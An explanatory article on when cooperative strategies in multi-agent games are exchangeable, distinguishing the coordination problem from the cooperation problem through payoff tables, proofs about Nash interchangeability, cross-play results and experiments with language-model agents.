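# Exchangeable Cooperative Strategies and the Coordination Problem in Multi-Agent Cooperation

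## What is a cooperative strategy in a game with many steps?

In game theory and multi-agent learning (machine learning with several agents in one environment), cooperative strategies are exchangeable when players who all mean to cooperate cannot fail merely because they picked different ways of doing so. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) assumed that the games they studied meet this condition. They noted that without it, players face a coordination problem (which way of cooperating to use) as well as a cooperation problem (whether to cooperate at all). They left the coordination problem to later work and named communication as one possible remedy.

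A small experiment with language models isolates the coordination problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The other, Bob, sits behind a wall and has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used the lit bulb to mean "cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean "dog" and guessed wrong. If both had used the same code, they would have earned 10 points, and removing the wall would have secured 5. The two models had the same goal and rewards, and each justified its own code as the usual or natural one.

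The players in Cat & Dog share a reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such shared-reward settings from competitive ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and from mixed-motive ones, where the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Peysakhovich and Lerer made their assumption for mixed-motive games, where a player may be tempted to exploit a partner who is willing to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of that temptation.

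### Payoffs, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the Prisoner's Dilemma with these numbers, the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

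A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the partner. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it yields more than any alternative whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection.

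Players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game because they can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for computer programs, even though entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. If the game is likely enough to continue, a player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than cooperate in every round.

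When two players both use tit-for-tat, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, as the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earn exactly the same, so both are best responses. Peysakhovich and Lerer wrote instead that the pair is not an equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. The pair fails a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to remain a best response after any history of play, even one that the strategies would never produce. Once somebody has defected by accident, a tit-for-tat player would do better to let it pass than to retaliate and set off further retaliation.

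### Games with states

In the Prisoner's Dilemma "cooperate" is the name of a move. Few real interactions come with such labels, and to study the rest, researchers use Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s under the name of stochastic games. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought them into reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward. A two-player Markov game consists of

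- a set of states, which are the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions;
- a reward function for each player, which turns the state and the actions into points.

A payoff table is the special case with a single state.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built a simple example called Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear at random. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The state is the position of the players and any coin on the board.

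A policy, or strategy, is a rule that tells a player what to do in every state, if need be by giving probabilities for the different actions. Where players see only part of the state, the policy works from what they see. The worth of a pair of policies to player 1 is the value function:

V₁(s, π₁, π₂) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the starting state, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, r₀, r₁ and so on are player 1's rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Player 2's value function V₂ has the same form. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead use the long-run average reward per step, which leads to the same best policies when γ is close enough to 1. Best response and Nash equilibrium are defined as before, with policies in place of moves and values in place of payoffs.

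The label "cooperate" does not carry over to single actions in a game with many steps. In Coins, a step to the left may bring a player towards a coin of its own colour at one moment and a coin of its partner's colour at another. Whether the step is part of a cooperative strategy depends on the colour and place of the coin and on what the player does next. As Leibo and colleagues put it, "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions". The same is true in Fishery, another game by Peysakhovich and Lerer, in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Fish appear young on one side, where they are worth 1 point, and swim to the other side, where they arrive mature and worth 3. An agent cooperates by repeatedly leaving the young fish for its partner, who cannot see it do so.

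### Cooperative pairs

If no action has the label, something else has to determine which policies count as cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich look at the total. A pair of policies (π₁, π₂) is a cooperative pair if no other pair gives a higher sum

V₁(s, π₁, π₂) + V₂(s, π₁, π₂).

In Coins, a player who picks up a coin of its own colour adds 1 to the joint total, while a player who picks up a coin of the other colour adds 1 and subtracts 2. The joint total is therefore highest when each player collects only coins of its own colour. In Fishery, a young fish left to swim across is worth three times as much as one caught immediately.

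A policy counts as cooperative only as one half of a cooperative pair, much as "a lit bulb means cat" is only half of a code. A game may have one cooperative pair or many. The question of exchangeability is whether policies taken from different cooperative pairs still give the highest total when played together.

A social dilemma is a game in which no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. If one player keeps to its half of the pair, the other gains by abandoning its own. Scores from the game Coins show how large this gain can be. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents to maximise the joint score and others to maximise only their own. Two cooperators averaged 68 points each, but when a cooperator met a selfish agent, the selfish agent scored 109 and the cooperator lost 56.

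Tit-for-tat seems to be a counterexample to this definition. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so they earn the highest possible total from the start of the game, yet they are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich deal with such cases by considering how the policies behave in every state, including states that play never reaches. After a defection, tit-for-tat players give up part of the joint total to punish, so they do not maximise the sum from that state. The threat of this punishment sustains their cooperation, and it requires memory. A policy that sees only the present board, with no record of the partner's earlier actions, cannot reward or punish those actions.

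Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that defining cooperation by the sum of payoffs is a choice. They consider it natural for the symmetric games they study, where both players are in the same position. People also care about how the total is divided, and a designer who shares that concern can replace the sum with another measure of group welfare.

Leibo and colleagues instead sort policies by behaviour. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. A policy that rarely uses the beam counts as cooperative, one that uses it often counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither. The game qualifies as a social dilemma if policies from the two groups, when played against each other, produce payoffs ordered as in a dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*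 (2025) also starts with separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies, and uses a measure of social welfare to judge their effect on the group.

Sorting by behaviour has advantages. Cooperation comes in degrees, and nobody can compute the exact maximum of the sum in a large game; Lerer and Peysakhovich use trained approximations. But labelling policies one at a time doesn't show whether two of them work well together. Two players might both keep their beams switched off and still get in each other's way at every apple. The sum would then fall below the maximum, so it is the better test for studying exchangeability.

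### Self-play and cross-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their cooperative policies with a modified form of self-play. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with its future partner. Their modification was to reward each agent with the sum of both players' rewards. The two agents learn together, so they play well with each other, but not necessarily with other partners.

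Researchers therefore report two scores. The self-play score is what two players who trained together earn. For the cross-play score, researchers take two pairs from separate training runs, combine player 1 of each with player 2 of the other, and average the two results. With several runs, the scores fill a square table, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play in the other cells.

The two scores can be far apart. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and receive 1 point if they choose the same one. Partners who train together soon settle on a lever and score 1. Partners from separate runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, and if their choices are random they match one time in ten. The gap also appears in more complex games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra,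 Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which agents prepare dishes together. On one layout, agents from ordinary self-play score 172 with their own partners and 36 with partners from another run of the same training method.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own partners, so a gap between the two scores does not always appear. This may be because all the game's good policies work well with one another, or because the training method arrives at the same ones each time even though not all of them do. The cooperative strategies are exchangeable only in the first case. Exchangeability depends only on the game, but cross-play scores also depend on the training method.

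### A dilemma with two ways to cooperate

The smallest game that contains both temptation and a choice between ways of cooperating needs three options. Each player chooses A, B or D, where A and B are two ways to cooperate and D is to defect:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 4 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, −1 | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

Two workshops might face such payoffs if each has promised to build one half of a machine. Playing A means working in millimetres, playing B means working in inches, and playing D means building nothing and selling the partner's drawings to a competitor. The two halves fit together and sell well if they are built in the same unit, and are scrap otherwise. The drawings sell for the same price in either unit.

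Each letter may stand for months of work. Leibo and colleagues use tables in the same way for long games. They let whole policies play each other and enter the average results as payoffs, so the table shows how the policies fare against one another but leaves out the individual steps.

D is strictly dominant. Against A, a player gets 4 from D, 3 from A and 0 from B. Against B, a player gets 4 from D, 3 from B and 0 from A. Against D, a player gets 1 from D and −1 from either A or B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (D, D), with a total payoff of 2. If only one player defects, the total is 3. (A, A) and (B, B) both give the highest total, 6, so these are the two cooperative pairs. The game is a social dilemma because a player in either pair gains by switching to D.

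The payoff table stays the same if A and B are swapped throughout, so neither has an advantage over the other. But the cooperative strategies of this game are not exchangeable, because combining player 1's half of (A, A) with player 2's half of (B, B) gives (A, B), where each player gets 0 points. Although neither player defects in (A, B), each gets one point less than if both had defected.

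## When are cooperative strategies exchangeable?

The workshops in (A, B) earn nothing because each follows its half of a different cooperative pair. Exchangeability excludes this outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer define it on Πᶜ, the set of all cooperative pairs of a game:

If (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) both belong to Πᶜ, then (π₁′, π₂) and (π₁, π₂′) belong to Πᶜ as well.

One can test a game by listing its cooperative pairs, swapping player 1's policies between them and checking whether the joint total stays at its maximum. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative pair, so it passes trivially. The game with options A, B and D fails because the swapped pairs (A, B) and (B, A) fall short of the maximum. The ten-lever game of Hu and colleagues also fails, because swapping policies between any two different matching pairs gives a score of zero.

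In a game with many steps, whether cooperative strategies are exchangeable can depend on the starting state. Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Once they have passed, they can follow different plans without colliding. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore define cooperative pairs, and exchangeability with them, relative to a starting state s. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave the state out because they assume that a pair of policies earns the same long-run average reward from every starting state.

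### One set of policies per player

Let C₁ be the set of player 1's policies that occur in at least one cooperative pair, and C₂ the same for player 2. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reserves the name "cooperative policy" for the members of these two sets: a policy qualifies if at least one partner policy completes a cooperative pair with it. Exchangeability holds exactly when

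Πᶜ = C₁ × C₂,

which means that every policy in C₁ forms a cooperative pair with every policy in C₂.

To prove this, first suppose the cooperative strategies are exchangeable, and take any π₁ from C₁ and any π₂′ from C₂. By the definitions of C₁ and C₂, there are policies π₂ and π₁′ for which (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are cooperative pairs. Exchangeability then makes (π₁, π₂′) cooperative too. Conversely, suppose Πᶜ is the full product C₁ × C₂. Any recombination of two cooperative pairs still takes one policy from C₁ and one from C₂, so it is also cooperative.

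In a payoff table, a full product is every cell where a chosen set of rows crosses a chosen set of columns. In the A/B/D game, rows A and B cross columns A and B in four cells, but only two of them reach the total of 6.

The product form determines whether "cooperative" is a useful label for a single policy. If Πᶜ is a full product, a designer who knows that a policy belongs to C₁ does not need to know which member of C₂ it will be paired with. Without the product form, the label can mislead. For example, A and B are both cooperative policies by the 2020 definition, but a player using A earns nothing with a partner using B.

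Cooperative strategies are guaranteed to be exchangeable if each player's action adds a fixed amount to the joint total, whatever the partner does. Each player can then maximise its own contribution separately, and any best policy for one can be paired with any best policy for the other without lowering the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperating always adds 3 and defecting always adds 1, which gives totals of 6, 4 and 2. In the A/B/D game, by contrast, the amount A adds depends on whether the partner also plays A.

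Fixed contributions are sufficient for exchangeability but not necessary. In Fishery, the value of leaving a young fish alone depends on whether the partner catches it later. But the two agents stay on opposite sides of the lake, so as long as both leave the young fish and catch the mature ones, the route one agent takes should make no difference to the other. The assumption of exchangeability is therefore plausible in Fishery, but much less so for two agents who share a small kitchen.

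### How the total is divided

Lerer and Peysakhovich add a second condition: all cooperative pairs must divide the total between the players in the same way. Exchangeability alone does not ensure this. Suppose two partners have earned 5 points each, and each may keep its points or give one to the other:

| | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| **Give** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

The total is 10 in every cell, so all four pairs are cooperative and they form a full product. But mixing policies from different pairs can change how the points are split. (Keep, Keep) and (Give, Give) each give both players 5 points, but if player 1 takes its policy from the first pair and player 2 from the second, player 1 gets 6 points and player 2 gets 4.

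The table is not yet a social dilemma, because (Keep, Keep) is an equilibrium. It becomes one if we add a third option, D, for defecting. A player who defects alone gets 7 and its partner gets 0, and if both defect, each gets 2. D is then strictly dominant, but the four original cells still have the highest total payoff.

In the A/B/D game, the recombined pairs lose the gains from cooperation, but both cooperative pairs give each player 3. So neither condition implies the other. A game can also violate both, as the Battle of the Sexes does. In this game, two people want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. *Decision Making in Partially Interactive Games I* (Kaneko, 1997) gives the payoffs. Players 1 and 2 receive 2 and 1 respectively if both choose player 1's favourite, 1 and 2 if both choose player 2's, and nothing if they choose different options.

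| Game | Exchangeable? | Same split in every cooperative pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes |
| A/B/D game | no | yes |
| Keep/Give game | yes | no |
| Battle of the Sexes | no | no |

Peysakhovich and Lerer do not state the condition on the split, but they seem to need it. Their agents compare their own reward with the reward they should get from mutual cooperation, and that benchmark is fixed only if every pair of cooperative strategies gives the agent the same reward.

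### More than two players

A cooperative profile is a list of policies, one for each of the n players, that gives the highest possible joint total. The cooperative strategies are exchangeable if replacing one player's policy in any cooperative profile with the same player's policy from any other cooperative profile always gives a cooperative profile.

Replacing one policy at a time is enough to reach every combination. Suppose we choose policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, one for each player, from any cooperative profiles. We start with the profile that supplied π₁, replace player 2's policy with π₂, then player 3's with π₃, and so on. Each replacement keeps the profile cooperative, so the profile we reach after n − 1 replacements, (π₁, π₂, …, πₙ), is cooperative too. The set of cooperative profiles is then the product C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ.

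When the condition fails, adding players can make a mismatch much more likely. If all players must pick the same one of two options and each picks at random, two players succeed half the time, while ten succeed on average once in 512 attempts.

Checking the players two at a time is also not enough. Suppose three people each set one switch for a lamp that lights when an even number of switches are up, and all three want light. Four of the eight possible settings light the lamp. Any pair of choices by two people appears in one of those four, so no two people's choices are incompatible by themselves. But those two choices leave the third person only one right choice, and if that person follows a different successful setting, the lamp may stay off.

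### Nash's interchangeable equilibria

A similar, older condition applies to equilibria. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, in which they choose among their options with fixed probabilities. But a game may have several equilibria, and players who aim for different ones may not reach any of them. Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other always gives an equilibrium. The solution of such a game is the set of all its equilibria. Nash showed, by the same argument of n − 1 replacements, that this set is a product of one set per player.

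Kaneko describes interchangeability as an extension of uniqueness. If a game has just one equilibrium, players do not have to choose between equilibria. If it has many interchangeable ones, each player can choose independently, because any of their own equilibrium strategies will do. If the equilibria are not interchangeable, Kaneko argues, players need further coordination, such as communication. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest the same remedy for cooperative strategies.

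One of the unsolvable games in Nash's paper gives each player 1 point if they choose matching options and −10 if they do not. Each of the two matching pairs is an equilibrium, and recombining them lowers each player's payoff by 11 points. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities and average −4.5 points each.

Another example has three equilibria. The players get 1 and 2 points in the first and 2 and 1 in the second, and in the third both choose at random. Nash noted that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first. The paper gives no reason, but one possibility is that if the players fail to match, a player aiming at the first equilibrium loses 1 point, while a player aiming at the second loses 4. So players can sometimes coordinate in an unsolvable game, but not because of interchangeability.

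For unsolvable games, Nash defined a sub-solution as a set of interchangeable equilibria that would no longer be interchangeable if any other equilibrium were added. Every game has at least one sub-solution. The same idea applies to cooperative pairs. In the A/B/D game, the largest sets of exchangeable pairs are {(A, A)} and {(B, B)}, and each amounts to a convention. Two players who draw their policies from the same set will coordinate, but they can't determine from the payoffs which set to use.

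### Why equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Nash pointed out that such games are always solvable. Let u(x, y) be player 1's payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Player 2 receives −u(x, y), so player 1 wants u to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then

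1. u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), because x is a best response to y;
2. u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), because y′ is a best response to x′ and so makes u as low as possible;
3. u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′), because x′ is a best response to y′;
4. u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y), because y is a best response to x.

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all four values are equal. In the recombined pair (x, y′), x gives player 1 u(x′, y′), the most player 1 can get against y′. Likewise, y′ keeps u at u(x, y), the lowest player 2 can make it against x. Each strategy is a best response to the other, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is (x′, y).

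According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a pair of strategies in such a game is an equilibrium exactly when it is a min-max pair, meaning that each strategy secures the best payoff its player can guarantee against any opponent. Each player can work out this guarantee without knowing the opponent's strategy. This also explains why any min-max strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any min-max strategy for the other.

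The proof fails when the players' interests partly coincide. Steps 2 and 4 turn a statement about player 2's payoff into one about player 1's, which is valid only when the two payoffs are exact opposites. In the matching game with payoffs of 1 and −10, let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be the two matching pairs. Step 1 holds because 1 ≥ −10, but step 2 fails because it would require −10 ≥ 1. Player 2's best response to x′ raises player 1's payoff along with its own, so the inequality is reversed.

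Having only two players is also essential. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues construct a three-player game whose payoffs always sum to zero but whose equilibria are not interchangeable. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 gains a point from player 2 if their choices match and loses one if they differ. Player 2 has the same arrangement with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. All heads and all tails are both equilibria. But if player 1 plays tails from the second equilibrium while the others play heads from the first, player 3 scores −2 and could score 2 by switching to tails. With three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third even though the payoffs sum to zero.

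Some games that are not zero-sum also have interchangeable equilibria. In unilaterally competitive games, a player who gains by changing its strategy alone always makes every other player worse off. Kats and Thisse showed in 1992 that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable for any number of players (recounted in Iimura, 2017, *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*). Each player also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

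Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in games between a defender, who assigns guards to targets, and an attacker, who picks a target. Guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attacker picks it, but the payoffs need not sum to zero. Both sides may gain when the attacker moves from a well-guarded, sensitive target to an unguarded, minor one. The proof matches each such game with a zero-sum game and rescales the attacker's probabilities so that the equilibria of the two games correspond one to one. Interchangeability therefore carries over from the zero-sum game.

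The defender's payoff can still vary between equilibria. In an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender always guards the first of two targets. The defender earns 1 if the attacker always strikes there and 2/3 if the attacker strikes there two-thirds of the time. As in the Keep/Give game, the players can recombine their strategies freely, but the payoffs depend on the combination.

Interchangeability protects players only when both choose equilibrium strategies. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several standard algorithms on small zero-sum games with many equilibria, such as a heads-or-tails game in which one player also has a safe option worth exactly the value of the game. In a further test on 180 randomly generated games, an algorithm called R-NaD found the equilibrium with the most random play in every game where both it and a rival, CFR+, converged. CFR+ found a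 less random equilibrium in 94% of those games. The difference doesn't affect payoffs when both players use equilibrium strategies, but it did against flawed opponents, by less than 0.02 in the games where Leal measured this.

Exchangeability has the same limit, since it covers only combinations of policies from C₁ and C₂. Two of player 1's cooperative policies may do equally well with every cooperative partner but lose different amounts to a defector or a partner who makes mistakes.

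### Cooperative pairs are not equilibria

Exchangeability is similar to interchangeability, but it applies to cooperative strategies rather than equilibria. In a social dilemma, no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, so a game can have either property without the other.

The A/B/D game is solvable in Nash's sense because (D, D) is its only equilibrium, so there are no strategies from different equilibria to recombine. But its cooperative strategies are not exchangeable.

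The reverse case arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defection is divided into two options, D₁ and D₂. Two defectors get 1 each if they choose the same option and 0 each if they choose different ones. All other payoffs are unchanged. Mutual cooperation is still the only cooperative pair, so exchangeability holds. But (D₁, D₁) and (D₂, D₂) are now both equilibria and (D₁, D₂) is not, so the players would have a coordination problem only if they defected.

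The two properties are linked if we change the rewards. Suppose each player receives the joint total instead of its own payoff, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's training of cooperative policies. No pair of policies gives a higher total than a cooperative pair, so neither player can gain by deviating from one, and every cooperative pair is an equilibrium of the new game. Exchangeability then means that the best equilibria of this game are interchangeable and that every recombination is also among the best. But the players' interests in the new game coincide completely, the opposite of a zero-sum game. The four inequalities give no reason to expect exchangeability there, so a designer has to establish it for the particular game.

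### Symmetry, equal outcomes and probability

Exchangeability is different from symmetry between the players. A game is symmetric if the players can trade places without changing what each position offers. The A/B/D game is symmetric, but its cooperative strategies are not exchangeable. A game between a pilot and a navigator may have no symmetry and still have exchangeable strategies, because exchangeability involves combining a pilot's policy from one pair with a navigator's policy from another. It never requires the pilot to use a policy made for the navigator.

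Symmetry between options can even cause the coordination problem. Nash defined symmetries of a game as relabellings of the strategies that leave the payoffs unchanged. Swapping the names A and B is one, so if (A, A) is a cooperative pair, (B, B) must be too. A rule that treats A and B alike has to choose between them at random. Two players who follow such a rule match half the time and average 1.5 points each, while either convention would give them 3.

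Two cooperative pairs may also produce the same outcome without being exchangeable. (A, A) and (B, B) both give each player a payoff of 3, but exchangeability depends on what happens when one player chooses A and the other chooses B. Lerer and Peysakhovich design their agents to judge a partner's moves by their effect on payoffs, so that the partner may use any of several "outcome-equivalent cooperative policies". This helps if the partner's policy differs only in harmless ways, such as the route it takes to a coin, but if the difference causes a mismatch, the payoffs are no longer equivalent.

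Finally, "exchangeable" has another meaning in probability theory, where random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010) applies this meaning in game theory, to equilibria that are mixtures of independent choices. Suppose a fair coin sends both players to A on heads and both to B on tails. Their choices are exchangeable in the probabilistic sense, because swapping the players leaves the joint probabilities unchanged, but the two cooperative pairs are not exchangeable in Peysakhovich and Lerer's sense. Cai and colleagues also call equilibrium strategies "exchangeable" when they mean interchangeable.

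The closer concept in probability theory is independence. Naumov and Nicholls (2013), in *On interchangeability of Nash equilibria in multi-player strategic games*, give a complete set of axioms for interchangeability, and the same axioms describe independence between random variables. For example, if someone picks one of the staircase lamp's four lit settings at random, the positions of any two switches are independent, but together they determine the position of the third.

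## How can one game pose a cooperation problem and a coordination problem?

A game poses a cooperation problem if it is a social dilemma, and a coordination problem if its cooperative strategies are not exchangeable. The A/B/D game poses both, but the two problems need not occur together.

For more on this issue, Peysakhovich and Lerer refer readers to *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, which presents a two-level model of social behaviour. An agent infers what the others intend and decides whether to cooperate or compete with them. It then plans the individual moves that carry out the decision.

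### Four combinations

A game can pose either problem, both or neither:

| | Exchangeable | Not exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Some cooperative pair is an equilibrium** | Prisoner's Dilemma with pooled rewards | matching game |
| **No cooperative pair is an equilibrium** | Prisoner's Dilemma | A/B/D game |

For an example with neither problem, suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma pool their points and split them equally. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating earns a player one point more than defecting, whatever the partner does, and there is only one way to cooperate. Without the pooling, there is still only one way to cooperate, but defecting earns more.

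The matching game has the opposite difficulty. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs under the name Pure Coordination:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both players choose A or both choose B, neither can gain by switching, so neither is tempted to. But if one player aims for (A, A) and the other for (B, B), they both get nothing. The A/B/D game combines this coordination problem with the temptation to defect.

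Because the two problems are independent, a remedy for one may not help with the other. A threat to punish defectors gives a player a reason not to choose D, but the player still doesn't know whether its partner will choose A or B. A convention of always choosing A removes that uncertainty but doesn't make D any less tempting.

Experiments with language models suggest that willingness to cooperate and skill at coordinating can also vary separately. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination rates all lay between 0.62 and 0.85. The coordination measure is rough, though, because it combines games such as Battle of the Sexes with matching pennies, in which one player wins by not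 matching the other.

### The cost of a second way to cooperate

Suppose the two workshops of the A/B/D game can choose among m units of measurement instead of two. They earn 3 points each if they choose the same unit and 0 if they choose different ones, and the payoffs for defection stay the same. Both are willing to cooperate, but they have no convention, so each picks a unit uniformly at random. Of the m² equally likely combinations, m are matches, so the chance of a match is 1/m and each workshop's expected score is 3/m points.

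| Ways to cooperate | Expected payoff for each willing player | Gain from defecting against a willing partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Each player gets 1 point if both defect. With three ways to cooperate, two players who are willing to cooperate score no higher on average than two defectors, and with four or more they score lower.

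The coordination problem also makes the cooperation problem more severe, as the last column shows. A defector earns 4 points from a willing partner whichever unit the partner picks, so its advantage over a player who guesses is 4 − 3/m. That advantage grows from 1 point when there is one way to cooperate to 3.7 points when there are ten.

In general, the break-even number is the payoff from successful cooperation divided by the payoff from mutual defection. If mutual defection gave each player 2 points instead of 1, two ways to cooperate would be too many for willing players to break even. If it gave 0.1, they would break even at thirty.

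The calculation also assumes that the players have no shared leaning. If both choose among three units with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, they match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), and each expects about 2 points. But a leaning helps only if the players share it. If one always picks millimetres and the other always picks inches, they never match, and both would do better to choose at random. The two language models in the Cat & Dog episode were in this position, since each treated its own code as the natural one.

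### Repetition creates more ways to cooperate

When players meet repeatedly, they can solve the cooperation problem by threatening to defect. A player using the strategy known as grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects forever. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates how much the players must value the future for this threat to work. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, the condition is

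3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

The left side is the value of earning 3 points in every round. The right side is the value of earning 4 points once and 1 point in every later round. The condition holds if the discount factor γ is at least 1/3.

In the A/B/D game, a grim trigger also has to specify what the partner must do. It can require A in every round, B in every round, or A and B in turn. If both players use the same version, each earns 3 points per round and could earn 4 once by defecting, so the threshold is 1/3 in all three cases. The same holds for any fixed sequence of As and Bs, and there are 1,024 such sequences for the first ten rounds alone. The repeated game therefore has infinitely many cooperative equilibria, although the one-shot game has none.

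Players do badly if they follow strategies from different equilibria. Suppose player 1 demands A in every round and player 2 demands B. In the first round they play (A, B) and get nothing. Each then treats the other as a defector, and both play D from the second round on. They do worse than two players who defected from the start, who would also have earned a point in the first round. The combination is not an equilibrium either, because player 1 could earn 3 points in every round by switching to B.

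If the players know which round is the last, threats of punishment fail and the coordination problem also disappears. Both players defect in the last round because no punishment can follow. Defecting in the round before can't change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The folk theorem generalizes these examples. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. A pair of payoffs is individually rational if each player gets more than its partner could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means more than 1 point per round, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. If two players are patient enough, any individually rational payoffs that the game allows can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium.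 With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition on the range of possible payoffs.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative pair of strategies when played once, but it has many equilibria when repeated. In a version where a lone defector gets 5 points, Garrido-Merchán finds that an equilibrium can give both players 3 points per round, or one player 4.3 and the other 1.01. The unequal outcome has a lower total, so it isn't cooperative in the sense used here, but a player could still insist on it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing about two agents from the fact that they "reached an equilibrium" of this game.

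The LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* compares repeated games to two friends who want to meet but prefer different pubs. If the players use grim triggers with incompatible demands, they end up defecting forever, although even an unfair agreement would have been better for both. The post suggests that players who are unsure of each other's demands cooperate a lot, since nobody has a reason to punish a partner for cooperating *more* than they demanded. This helps when cooperation is a matter of degree, but not in the A/B/D game, where no action satisfies both a partner who demands A and a partner who demands B.

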